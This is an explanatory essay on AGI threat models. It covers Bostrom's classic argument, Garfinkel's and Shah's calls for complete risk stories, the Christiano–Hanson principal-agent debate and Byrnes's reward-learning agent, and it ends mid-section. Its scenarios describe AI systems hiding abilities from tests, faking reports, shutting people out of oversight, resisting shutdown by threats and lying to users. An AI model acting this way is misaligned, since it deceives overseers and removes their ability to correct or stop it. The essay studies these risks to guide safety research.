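# Threat-model stories for AGI: the case for describing how it is built, what it looks like and how it fails

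## What a threat model is, and how AI risk was argued before 2020

In AI safety research, a threat model is an account of how a particular danger from AI could come about. The most demanding kind is a complete story of how people build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), what sort of system it is, and how it leads to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Researchers had argued for years that AI might end in such a catastrophe, but few had written down the whole course of events. In 2020 and 2021, Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah asked their fellow researchers to do so. Several answered, but others thought the exercise was a mistake, either because such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong or because the argument for risk should not depend on how AGI comes about.

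### Basic terms

People use "AGI" in many ways. In the slides for the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah uses it for any powerful AI system and deliberately leaves open how powerful. That loose sense is enough for what follows.

Most of the stories start from machine learning, in which a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules developers write by hand. Developers begin with a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers little by little so that the network scores better on some measure. In training by prediction, the measure is how well the network fills in missing text. One of Shah's slides gives the example "The chef cooked the ___". Whenever the network gives the actual missing word a low probability, the procedure adjusts the numbers to make that word more likely.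 In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the network acts and a person or a program scores the result. A chess program that gets a point for each win and nothing for a loss can learn this way without seeing a human game. Chatbot developers use both methods, usually prediction first.

Neither measure quite matches what the developers want. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its designers or users did not intend. A mild example is a news feed that is meant to inform its readers but learns to keep them scrolling instead.

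Sometimes the fault lies in the training signal. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it drops into a bin. A robot that tips the bin out on the floor and starts again will earn more reward than one that finishes the job. This is specification gaming, where a flawed signal lets a system score well in a way its designers did not want.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward signal is correct but the system learns the wrong aim, because the wrong aim and the right one led to the same behaviour during training. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for sending out urgent parcels first, and every urgent parcel in the training warehouse has a red label. The robot may learn to send out red-labelled parcels first. If so, in a warehouse where red marks fragile goods, it will still sort quickly and competently, but it will put fragile parcels ahead of urgent ones. A better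 reward would fix the cleaning robot but not the parcel robot, whose reward was already correct.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival along the way. The claim is about agents in general and has little to do with training. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares these agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

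### The classic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if its designers gave it no attachment to its own existence. It has a similar reason to protect its present goals from change, since a later version of itself with other goals would stop working toward the current ones. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that openly changes its goals to win the trust of trading partners.

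He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. A superintelligence could have the sole purpose of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or filling the universe with paperclips. Bostrom adds that simple goals like these would be easier to build in than human-like values. But the thesis is only about logical possibility, so it doesn't establish how likely a real training process is to produce a bad goal.

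The classic argument, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky both made, adds a premise about speed. An AI system becomes able to improve itself and soon far surpasses every person and rival system. Its intelligence does not guarantee that its goals are good. Whatever its goals are, it has reason to gather power and resources, many of which people need to live. Bostrom gave the fullest version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, the book's conclusion is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", which is a weaker claim than that it will happen.

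In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave two reasons to expect a sudden leap in AI capability. First, they took software to be the bottleneck, so by the time somebody finds the right program, there may be a glut of computers on which to run many fast copies of it. Second, they saw no reason for progress to pause at the human level, since humans are only the first species able to produce a technological civilization, and possibly the least intelligent that could. They acknowledged that the easy improvements might run out early, which would make a leap less likely. They also argued that an AI system with no hostility toward people could make human survival unlikely by using the available energy for other purposes. Such a system might feign benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

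Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traces three of Bostrom's claims to the assumption of a sudden leap in capability: that a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a system might behave well until it could safely turn on its makers. If capability rises gradually, one would expect weaker systems to attempt the same deception first and get caught. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped the leap and argued that misaligned systems spread through the economy could slowly push human values aside. Others turned to dangers that do not depend on misalignment, such as deliberate misuse or a greater chance of war between major powers. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which of them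 motivated a given researcher. Even the old argument rested on a thin literature. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel pointed out that there was very little writing on existential accidents beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

The lack of stories was partly deliberate. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote in 2010 that they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Several of them had contributed to a 2009 conference paper whose title was about moving AI futurism from storytelling to probability distributions. They suggested that researchers instead build models with tools from game theory, economics and computer security.

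Bostrom's 2012 paper explains well how one can do without a story. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, we can expect it to inherit human motives. If neither applies, we can look at the instrumental reasons that nearly any agent would have, even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. The classic argument relies on this third method, so discoveries about how engineers build AI systems cannot easily upset it. But it leaves out how anyone would come to build such an agent. Shah's definition of a threat model covers both how AGI comes about and how it leads to catastrophe, so the classic argument is missing the first part.

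### The borrowed phrase

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where it has a narrower meaning. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write Internet standards, defines it as a description of what the designers assume an attacker can do. It should cover what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much control they have over the system. Designers use it to identify the threats that concern them and explicitly rule others out of scope.

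Designers of Internet protocols usually assume that the computers at both ends of a connection have not been compromised, and that the attacker controls nearly everything in between. The attacker can read, delete or change any packet on the network, or forge a new one. A designer who accepts these assumptions has to encrypt messages and check who sent them, but may ignore a user whose laptop the attacker already controls, because protecting that user is extraordinarily difficult.

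Rescorla's 2001 textbook *SSL and TLS* defends ruling threats out, which can look like negligence, with the example of an unbreakable safe. The safe is of little use if somebody has hidden a video camera in the office and can film the papers whenever the owner takes them out. Almost every system is open to some attack, and designers who try to counter all of them reach a deadlock. They therefore conventionally left out attacks that merely shut a service down, which mattered but which nobody knew a good way to prevent. Wrongly excluding an attack can do serious harm. When an attack that everyone thought impractical turns out to be simple, users stay exposed until the designers counter it.

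Security designers can describe a threat without telling a story. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board about mass surveillance, starts with an idealized eavesdropper who could spy on the whole Internet undetected, then extends the eavesdropper's assumed abilities using attacks that had already come to light. It hardly matters who the eavesdropper is or what happens next. Designers can work this way because the attacker is someone else, and they can assume the worst about that attacker. With AGI, the possible adversary is the product itself, and its abilities and aims depend on how its developers made it. That makes it hard to describe the threat for long without describing how the AGI is made.

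### Three uses of the term in AI safety

People used the phrase in different ways after the move, and two of its meanings appear in a 2021 exchange. In *AMA* ("ask me anything"), Christiano took questions as he was starting a new research organization, the Alignment Research Center. Neel Nanda, another alignment researcher, asked why people had written so little on concrete threat models for existential catastrophe. Christiano answered that he thought of a threat model as "a model of the space of threats" that everyone can make for themselves, not as an item on a short list that somebody might discover.

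Shah said that Nanda was probably using "threat model" the way Shah did, to mean one part of a divided space of threats. He compared this to choosing a particular set of attacker capabilities in security, but then doubted the comparison, because in security one may hope to choose a model broad enough to cover every threat one expects to meet. Christiano suggested that, in the security sense, a threat would be a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. A threat model would be a looser description, such as attackers who might know of one or two secret software flaws and might have a helper inside the company, but not one with administrator's rights. On that reading, there are even more possible threat models than threats.

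A third meaning appears in the glossary of the Alignment Forum, the website where much of this discussion took place. In *Threat Models (AI)*, Quinn and Pfau define a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk" plays out, then quote Shah's definition as the ideal for AI. A later version of *Threat Models (AI)* keeps the wording, but contributors have used the label broadly. By mid-2026 they had applied it to a narrative called "A Story of AI Risk", an argument called "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin", a catalogue of the main sources of AI risk, and a post asking whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans.

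The answer to Nanda's question depends on which meaning of "threat model" is used. If it means an account of all the dangers, anyone who has thought about AI risk already has one and at most needs to write it down. If it means an account of one part of the danger, few had been properly described in 2021. Christiano told Nanda that most researchers have expectations about separate questions, such as how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences or how well people will understand those systems. A concrete story differs from both kinds of threat model because it commits its author to a whole set of such guesses at once. It can illustrate one part of the danger well without showing how much of the whole that part makes up. From here on, "threat model" has Shah's meaning, and "scenario" means a narrative of one possible future, whether or not its author thinks it the most likely one.

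### One danger in three forms

A list of dangers may include specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, with at most a short note that the system exploits flaws in its reward. Such an entry helps ensure that nobody forgets the problem, but it leaves open how severe the harm would be, which could range from a dirty floor to the end of human civilization.

An abstract argument makes a broader claim, about any sufficiently capable system that learns from reward, whoever builds it. Developers can only reward what they can measure, which differs from what they want. A more capable system finds more ways to raise the measurement without doing the work, and some of those ways involve taking control of the measuring. So a sufficiently capable system will tend to end up in conflict with the people who score it. Someone who disagrees has to dispute a premise, for example by arguing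 that developers will fix the measurements as fast as the system finds flaws in them.

A complete story might go like this. A company trains a large network to predict text, then trains it by reward on office work that takes weeks, such as running a supplier's accounts. Nobody has time to read everything the network produces, so the reward comes from customer ratings and quarterly figures. Making the figures look good earns as much reward as running the business well, and is often easier. The finished system plans skillfully, aims at good figures, and has learned a great deal about how auditors work. Firms that use it beat firms that don't, and government departments follow. Now and then an audit finds invented numbers. The developers penalize those inventions in the next round of training, but the ones auditors cannot find remain. Some years later, copies of the system run most factories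 and power stations, along with the sensors and reports through which people would learn of a problem. The surest way to keep the figures high is now to stop anyone from correcting them. The copies shut people out of the reporting systems, and people no longer control anything they could use to force their way back in.

A reader can now dispute particular claims in the story. A company might not base the reward on quarterly figures. The network might come to aim at something that happened to go along with the figures in training, rather than at the figures themselves. The copies might not act together, and governments might not hand over power stations after the first accounting scandal. Researchers could test some of these doubts on existing systems, and a company could change what it bases the reward on. Showing that any one of these claims is wrong would refute the story as told, but not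 the abstract argument.

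## The call for complete stories: Garfinkel and Shah

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* first drew Ben Garfinkel into the field. By July 2020, when the careers organization 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with him, he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and no longer found the book's central argument convincing. He still thought AI safety deserved far more money than it was getting, but he was bothered by how little anyone had written down.

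### Garfinkel's complaint

One of Garfinkel's objections, in the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, is to the vocabulary of the classic argument. Its proponents use words that nobody can define sharply, such as "intelligence", "goals" and "optimization power", to reason about machines that nobody has seen, and they rely on toy examples such as the paperclip maximizer. Garfinkel compared the result to Zeno's paradox, the ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible. That argument has only about three steps and its conclusion is obviously false, yet by Garfinkel's account nobody could say clearly what was wrong with it until around 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts. If the conclusion had been less absurd, the flaw might have gone unnoticed for much longer. He therefore wanted to give some weight to blunt common-sense objections, such as asking why anyone would build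 something that bad.

Garfinkel had a more specific worry about instrumental convergence. Its defenders often argue that the agent we build will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead a capable agent to do so. Garfinkel objected that engineers don't choose designs at random. Most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, but airplanes don't fly with open windows. To predict what a future technology will be like, he said, we have to ask what process will produce it and whether that process favours benign designs. This amounts to asking for a development model, though he didn't use the term.

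Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the newer arguments, such as Christiano's, but most of them consisted of "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". People were donating millions of dollars and changing careers because of AI risk, and he thought nobody would accept such a thin basis for worrying about climate change. He didn't conclude that the risk was unreal. Finding a doubtful assumption and a missing step in a mathematical proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, since someone may yet repair the proof, but until then the theorem remains unproven.

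When asked how much his own views had changed, Garfinkel guessed that the probability he gave to an existential accident had dropped by roughly a factor of ten. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 percent. He thought that was low for his field but more than enough to justify a lot of work.

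Garfinkel thought that safety researchers held very different pictures of the risk, and that many of these were unpublished, either in their heads or "in private Google docs". As a result, readers who noticed a gap in the published argument tended to assume that some private document filled it, and kept quiet. Others took the lack of criticism as a sign that experts had checked the argument thoroughly.

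His remedy was for more people to write down their own version of the case, even if they repeated one another. Writing down an argument that seems tight in conversation often exposes a gap, and a stranger may raise an objection that no colleague would. He thought even somebody with five free hours a week could improve on a ten-page post by writing a twenty-page one. On the forum he added that a shared understanding of different "AI risk threat models" would presumably help researchers choose what to work on. He didn't specify what such an account should contain.

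### Christiano's story and the economists

Garfinkel gave the debate that began with Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) as an example of one that had stopped too early. Christiano wanted to replace the picture of a single AI system that takes its makers by surprise, and he offered a two-part alternative.

In the first, trouble comes from the gap between what people can measure and what they want. I can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many kinds of persuasion and seeing which works, but trial and error is little use for helping him work out whether he *should* vote for her, because I can't quickly check whether I succeeded. Machine learning makes people much better at the first kind of task than at the second. So companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing the reports. For a while people notice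 and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand them over to the same sort of trial and error. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible network behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well too, since doing good work helps it gain influence while people are watching. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope is that training changes a network gradually, so the network might settle on roughly the right aim before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful to it. But if such systems do spread through the economy, selecting those that seem nice only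 rewards the appearance of niceness. At some point, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, so many automated systems fail together that people cannot recover. The failure could also be quiet, with generals finding one day that their orders have no effect.

This risk model is vivid but includes very little about how anyone builds the systems. Christiano wrote that his concern about influence-seeking "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training", and that it would apply equally to a messy economy of interacting programs. He also warned that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely.

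The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that economists had studied this sort of problem for decades. When a principal hires an agent, the agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, so a mechanic, for example, can charge for repairs the car didn't need. Economists call what an agent gains from this hidden knowledge an agency rent. Hanson found it plausible that rents grow in proportion to the work, so agents who produce twice as much value keep about twice as much and the principal still comes out ahead. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would grow until people were far worse off than without the agents. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with cleverer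 advisers.

Christiano answered in the comments that the same models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that someone who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning is in much the same position as someone who lacks the adviser's information. In his view, the child monarch is in danger because, once the ruler of a neighbouring kingdom has brilliant advisers, the child has to defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. Hanson replied that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent did not show huge rents either, and that if Christiano thought a gap in intelligence caused large losses, he should produce a model in which it did. The exchange ended there, and Garfinkel thought that someone should read the economics literature.

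Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release. In the meantime, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who wrote *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous rents. He said it didn't. In his story, AI systems would earn ordinary rents, grow rich on them and become a rival power, much as China's growth makes Americans richer in absolute terms but leaves them with a smaller share of the world's influence. The great loss would come later, if the systems used what they had gained to shape the future or to fight. Economists who study agency estimate how much an agent can extract, not what the agent then does with it, so they wouldn't count it as an agency rent if an employee bought a gun with her wages and shot her employer.

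Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had hardly studied cases where the principal reasons less well than the agent, which was the situation in dispute. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, they knew of only two such papers. The literature was also a poor test of the classic argument, which warns that an AI system may do something its makers never thought of, because nearly all the economic models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that one could easily write a model in which someone pays for lower carbon emissions, overlooks a chemical reaction that would achieve this by killing everyone, and so rewards the agent for killing everyone. Few economists would bother, because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing work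 gave little evidence for or against either story, though new models could help to estimate how much wealth AI systems might accumulate.

Hanson objected that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case, and that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory. He was right that nobody had produced the model he asked for, but its absence is weak evidence because so few economists had tried to build one.

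The exchange supports Garfinkel's complaint, though neither side intended it to. Hanson took Christiano to mean that people would end up poorer in absolute terms, and Carlier and Davidson thought this a fair reading of the post. Garfinkel seems to have read it the same way. He objected that life had kept getting better since the Industrial Revolution, even as people increasingly relied on crude measures. Christiano had mainly meant that people would lose their share of control, perhaps while growing richer. So careful readers had argued over the story for almost a year without agreeing on what its catastrophe was. Garfinkel later said that Carlier and Davidson had largely persuaded him, though he thought there was more to do.

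Interest in the economics has since revived because there are now AI agents to apply it to. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have names for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aims. That may help people design contracts and checks for such systems, but it doesn't settle whether cleverer agents leave their principals worse off.

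### The defence of the classic arguments

Some people thought Garfinkel had attacked arguments that nobody had made. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020) introduces 80 minutes of video on the interview and objects that several of his targets appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over sudden leaps in AI capability. A spoken interview is also a poor place for close criticism, because the speaker gives no page references and can't weigh every qualification. Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, agreed that the format had drawbacks and pointed to written versions of several of the arguments. Still, Garfinkel wants everyone to be more explicit, so it is awkward if his opponents can't tell which passages he is criticizing.

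Another reader on the forum argued that the classic claims were sound but that people had applied them too literally. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence may both be true, but one still needs further premises about how people will develop AI. Garfinkel largely agreed. He accepted both theses as usually stated, and objected only that they come nowhere near establishing a high level of risk, though writers had often treated them as almost enough to do so. Here the two differ less about the arguments than about how generously to read the people who made them.

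Wei Dai, who had been writing about AI risk for years, raised a harder objection. Garfinkel was reassured that a system's goals and abilities develop together. He reasoned that engineers building a cleaning robot whose only goal is to remove dust would notice their mistake long before the robot could open a door, let alone take over the world. Dai replied that this joint development could make things worse. If the same process produces both goals and abilities, people might know exactly what goals they want but be unable to produce them, because the only process that yields a capable system also gives it the wrong goals.

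Garfinkel answered by trying to tell the story. He supposed that people could build extremely capable systems but still had to write the reward by hand. Nobody sane would knowingly switch on a machine that was going to kill them, so he looked for someone who might. A state might keep such a system as a doomsday weapon, in place of nuclear arms, or a group that wanted to end the world might get hold of one. He thought both unlikely, because a state would struggle to advertise a weapon that nobody could show worked, and few people want to destroy the world. Telling the story was useful because Dai's objection sounded serious in the abstract, but Garfinkel could judge it only after saying who would do what. However, his story covers only a danger that people recognize in advance. He thought people were also unlikely to deploy a dangerous system that seemed safe to them, because with many systems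 in use and fairly gradual progress, he expected some to get caught misbehaving early.

### Shah's four claims

Rohin Shah specified what to write, which Garfinkel had left open. On 14 February 2021 he gave a talk at an online meetup for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. He had just joined the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, though the views were his own. The announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), says that it is very hard to know which alignment research is worth doing. Shah proposed starting with a story of how we get from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, then judging a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

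In his slides, Shah split the story into a development model and a risk model, joined at AGI. He argued, by going through cases, that solutions will not apply to real systems unless their inventors have a development model, and that risk models are important for finding solutions in the first place. He also argued that the two models must use the same notion of AGI and that nobody yet had compelling examples.

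A utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a number to every possible outcome and chooses the plan it expects to lead to the highest number. The risk model for such an agent is instrumental convergence. Shah's slide has two question marks in place of a development model. When asked how likely AGI is to be a utility maximizer, he drew a shrug instead of giving an estimate.

Yet people who start from this picture have proposed many solutions. An engineer could have the agent stop at a good enough outcome instead of the best, or learn its utility function by watching people. The engineer could also penalize the agent for changing the world too much, so that it maximizes *U* − *λI*, where *U* is the utility of an outcome, *I* measures the impact on the world and *λ* sets how heavily impact counts. These are serious ideas, but to subtract a penalty from *U*, the engineer has to know where *U*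 is, and a network that has learned to predict text contains billions of numbers, none of them labeled as *U*.

Stories about deep reinforcement learning and language models have the opposite gap. Anyone can describe how these systems come about, because companies were already building them, and Shah found it plausible that either route would lead to AGI. But in 2021 he had no account of how a better text predictor would lead to catastrophe. He therefore offered no solution, since a researcher who doesn't know what goes wrong can't say what would prevent it.

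Shah tried to fill both gaps with his own threat model, which he labelled "bad generalization". Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. It is dangerous because it is still capable. Suppose a system has spent years planning deliveries for a city's shops, where more visits always meant better business. During a lockdown, it might use everything it knows about people to get them back into the shops.

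Shah thought it debatable, but more likely than not, that AGI would come from networks trained on diverse data. The story also suggested things to do:

- train the network on the right objective;
- look inside it to check that it has learned the right concepts;
- search deliberately for situations in which it generalizes badly, and train on those;
- choose data and network designs that lead to the wanted generalization;
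- detect unfamiliar situations and switch to a safe fallback.

The last of these proposals best shows how the method works. It would be odd to suggest it to someone worried about utility maximizers, who expects the agent to be dangerous in any situation, because it makes sense only if the trouble starts when the world changes. The right objective does little by itself against that kind of trouble, since the parcel robot's reward was already correct.

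Later that year Shah gave more concrete examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play a video game in which it had to jump over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the network still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right end and stayed there. Shah didn't think this proved that networks pick up arbitrary goals, because specialists could probably have predicted the result, since "go right" is simpler to learn than what a coin looks like.

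He also imagined an assistant that learns to arrange meetings by email. Email programs then add a way to vote on times with emojis, and everyone switches to it. The assistant could use the new feature, but its training rewarded only meetings arranged in the old way. So it replies that it doesn't know how to use the new polls, because saying so is likely to get the meeting arranged by email. This would be a lie if a person said it, but Shah called it a mild annoyance at worst.

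### Do the claims hold?

The claim about development models is right for any solution that changes the inside of a system, as the missing *U* shows, but it is too strong for solutions in general. A government that limits access to advanced chips doesn't need to know how a network represents its goals. Ideas can also carry over from one development model to another. Shah's list for utility maximizers includes learning what people want from their behaviour, and developers now use a similar idea when they train language models on human ratings.

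Shah called development models crucial but risk models only important, and the weaker claim is easier to accept. Shah and his DeepMind colleagues later applied the same standard to other people's accounts in their *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), weighing each by how well it helps to generate alignment projects or choose between them. Someone with no particular catastrophe in mind might still study the insides of neural networks because they don't know what the networks contain, and find something useful, but a risk model is more help in deciding what to study next.

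The requirement that both models describe the same AGI is the strongest of the four, and one can write down why. For a system of some kind *X*,

P(catastrophe through *X*) = P(people build *X*) × P(catastrophe, given that they build *X*).

If the development model gives the first factor for text predictors and the risk model gives the second for utility maximizers, their product is not the probability of any event. Someone who believes that every sufficiently capable system will act like a utility maximizer can connect the two, but must argue for that connection.

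Shah's own story has a gap here. The slides end with a system that no longer does what people want, and the assistant that dislikes emojis fits that description. For a system to cause extinction, he told the Future of Life Institute, it must have learned some unintended objective, understand that people will switch it off if it misbehaves, and so behave well until they no longer can. The risk model therefore depends on long-range plans in service of an objective, while the development model describes only networks that can do many things. Shah saw the gap, and was sympathetic to the idea that a trained network might not care about anything enough to remake the world for it. He argued that nobody knew which objective training would produce, or whether it would produce one at all, and that this ignorance was a reason for worry. He later put forward a fuller development model, in which training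 is a search through possible programs.

The claim that no compelling examples existed is harder to test, since readers differ in what they find compelling. Christiano's two-part story was the obvious candidate, but by his own account it did not depend on how training works. Shah repeated the claim on his last slide, right after presenting his own threat model, so he evidently didn't think he had filled the gap.

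### A complete story or two sketches?

In his announcement, Shah asks for a story that runs from today's world to the catastrophe. But the threat model in his slides is only four short phrases on one slide, with no dates, companies or governments. The four claims support a sketch like this better than a complete story. Both factors in the formula can come from rough sketches, provided that the sketches are of the same system. His test for research also works better with a sketch. Ruling out one catastrophe in which a particular company releases a particular product in a particular year hardly matters unless the same technique also rules out thousands of similar catastrophes, so the important details are the ones those catastrophes share.

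Both sketches need a description of the finished system, the system picture. Byrnes (2021) made this explicit in *My AGI Threat Model*, where he answered the call with an agent that learns and plans from reward. He paraphrased Shah as wanting stories of how people develop AGI, "what the AGI then looks like", and what might then go catastrophically wrong. He also quoted Garfinkel as wanting "a picture of the risk...grounded in reality". Shah's slides have only the word "AGI" in the middle position, and most of the difficulties with his story arise because that word has to cover so much. A matched pair of sketches with a detailed system picture between them therefore seems to be enough for choosing technical research. It is not enough for judging whether regulators would notice in time or whether rival companies would stop, because that requires going through the events in order.

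### Garfinkel's scenario

Garfinkel went through the events himself in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London on 20 May 2023. Alexander Saeri wrote up the talk as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023), which Garfinkel judged essentially accurate. In it, AI is developed the way companies were developing chatbots, by training a network first on prediction and then with feedback. The first stage, which Garfinkel nicknamed "cranking the handle", uses 90 to 99 percent of the computing power and produces abilities that nobody chose. Feedback can discourage the network from using these abilities but may not remove them.

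The story starts ten years from now. A leading company is testing a system that can carry out long-term plans and far exceeds human skill at persuasion, hacking, extortion and weapon design. The company has found some of these abilities and believes that feedback removed them, but the system has learned not to show them during tests. The company releases many copies with full access to the Internet, and a large number of them run unmonitored. The copies keep learning from experience and become less alike. Some begin to do harm, and by the time people notice, society depends on the systems, copies have spread to computers where they are hard to find, and some can threaten anyone who tries to shut them down.

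This story improves on the 2019 and 2021 stories by Shah's standard, because the system in the second half is recognizably the product of the training in the first. It also contains two things that Garfinkel had doubted in the interview, where he struggled to see how dangerous deception could go unnoticed unless progress came in jumps. His scenario includes a jump, since the new system is "a significant leap from previously deployed systems". Someone who expects steady progress can therefore reject the story at that step, for the reasons Garfinkel gave earlier.

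Garfinkel's purpose had also changed. In 2020 he wanted better arguments so that people could decide how much attention AI deserved compared with pandemics or climate change. In 2023 he set the probability aside. He considered three possibilities, that we are safe whatever we do, doomed whatever we do, or on a tightrope where careful action makes the difference. He argued that people should mostly plan for the tightrope, even if it is unlikely, because their choices matter only in that case. A story that serves this purpose has to show where someone could step in, and his does. Better tests might reveal the abilities that the system hides. Regulators could require a licence before the company releases a system with dangerous abilities, monitoring could pick up the first harmful copies, and a reliable way to shut the system down would matter most before the copies spread. But the story ends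 only with "Catastrophe occurs as a result". Garfinkel doesn't say which of the threats the systems carry out, or why people could never recover.

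## Byrnes's answer: an agent that learns and plans from reward

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety research, answered the call in March 2021, the month after Shah's talk. He admired an earlier answer by Richard Ngo but wanted a more specific one that covered how people build AGI, why it may cause catastrophic accidents and what to do about them. *My AGI Threat Model* gives a development model, a system picture and a risk model for the same machine. In one of Byrnes's examples, a programmer wants her AGI to do whatever she wants it to do, and she very much wants to solve climate change.

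### Why this design

Byrnes expects AGI to come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can compare plans before acting. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules. It built a model of each game from experience and used it to search through possible moves. Byrnes sees the AGI he describes as a natural extension of such programs.

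His other reason is that he thinks human intelligence works in more or less this way. If so, we already know that the design can produce general intelligence, which is less certain for every other route. It would also mean that AI engineers and neuroscientists are working towards the same design, the engineers by improving these algorithms and the neuroscientists by trying to work out the ones the brain already runs.

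This second reason rests on disputed neuroscience. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during a lifetime, chiefly the cortex, and a part that evolution wired in advance and that supplies the rewards, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he says the learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The region that mostly overlaps with it takes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. Those figures suggest that the region matters for flexible behaviour, but not that it starts out blank.

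Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher who proposed a related idea in 2016, calls Byrnes's synthesis remarkable. But Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject it, because they think the cortex comes with specialized inborn modules. If they are right, engineers may have to copy much more than a learning algorithm. The brain would then be weaker evidence about how easily this route will work, though the argument from MuZero would still stand.

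### The parts of the agent

The agent has four parts. It learns three of them, and programmers write the fourth.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| World-model (learned) | What the agent observes, and any plan it is considering | Predictions, in terms of concepts the model has learned |
| Value function (learned) | The concepts active in the world-model | An estimate of how good a situation or plan is |
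| Planner (learned) | Possible actions and thoughts, with their predictions and values | The plan the agent carries out |
| Reward calculator (written by people) | Whatever the programmers choose, such as a camera feed or a button | A reward, which corrects the value function |

Since the value function works on concepts, even an abstract thought such as "differentiate both sides of the equation" can have a value. Byrnes considers the long debate over whether advanced AI will have goals irrelevant here, because engineers will have built this agent to pursue them: its planner looks for plans with high value. Which goals it pursues depends on what the value function has learned so far, which depends on the rewards. Byrnes points out that if the reward calculator always returned zero, MuZero would keep making random moves forever.

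In the programmer's case, the reward might come from a button she presses whenever she is pleased. The agent's world-model develops concepts of her, her wishes, the button and the atmosphere. The value function has to learn which of these concepts to credit for the rewards.

In textbook reinforcement learning, the value of a situation *s* is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

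Here E means the average over what might happen, *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent can't wait for the whole future to find out whether its estimate was right, so it compares the estimate with the one it makes a step later, in situation *s*′:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r*₀ + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

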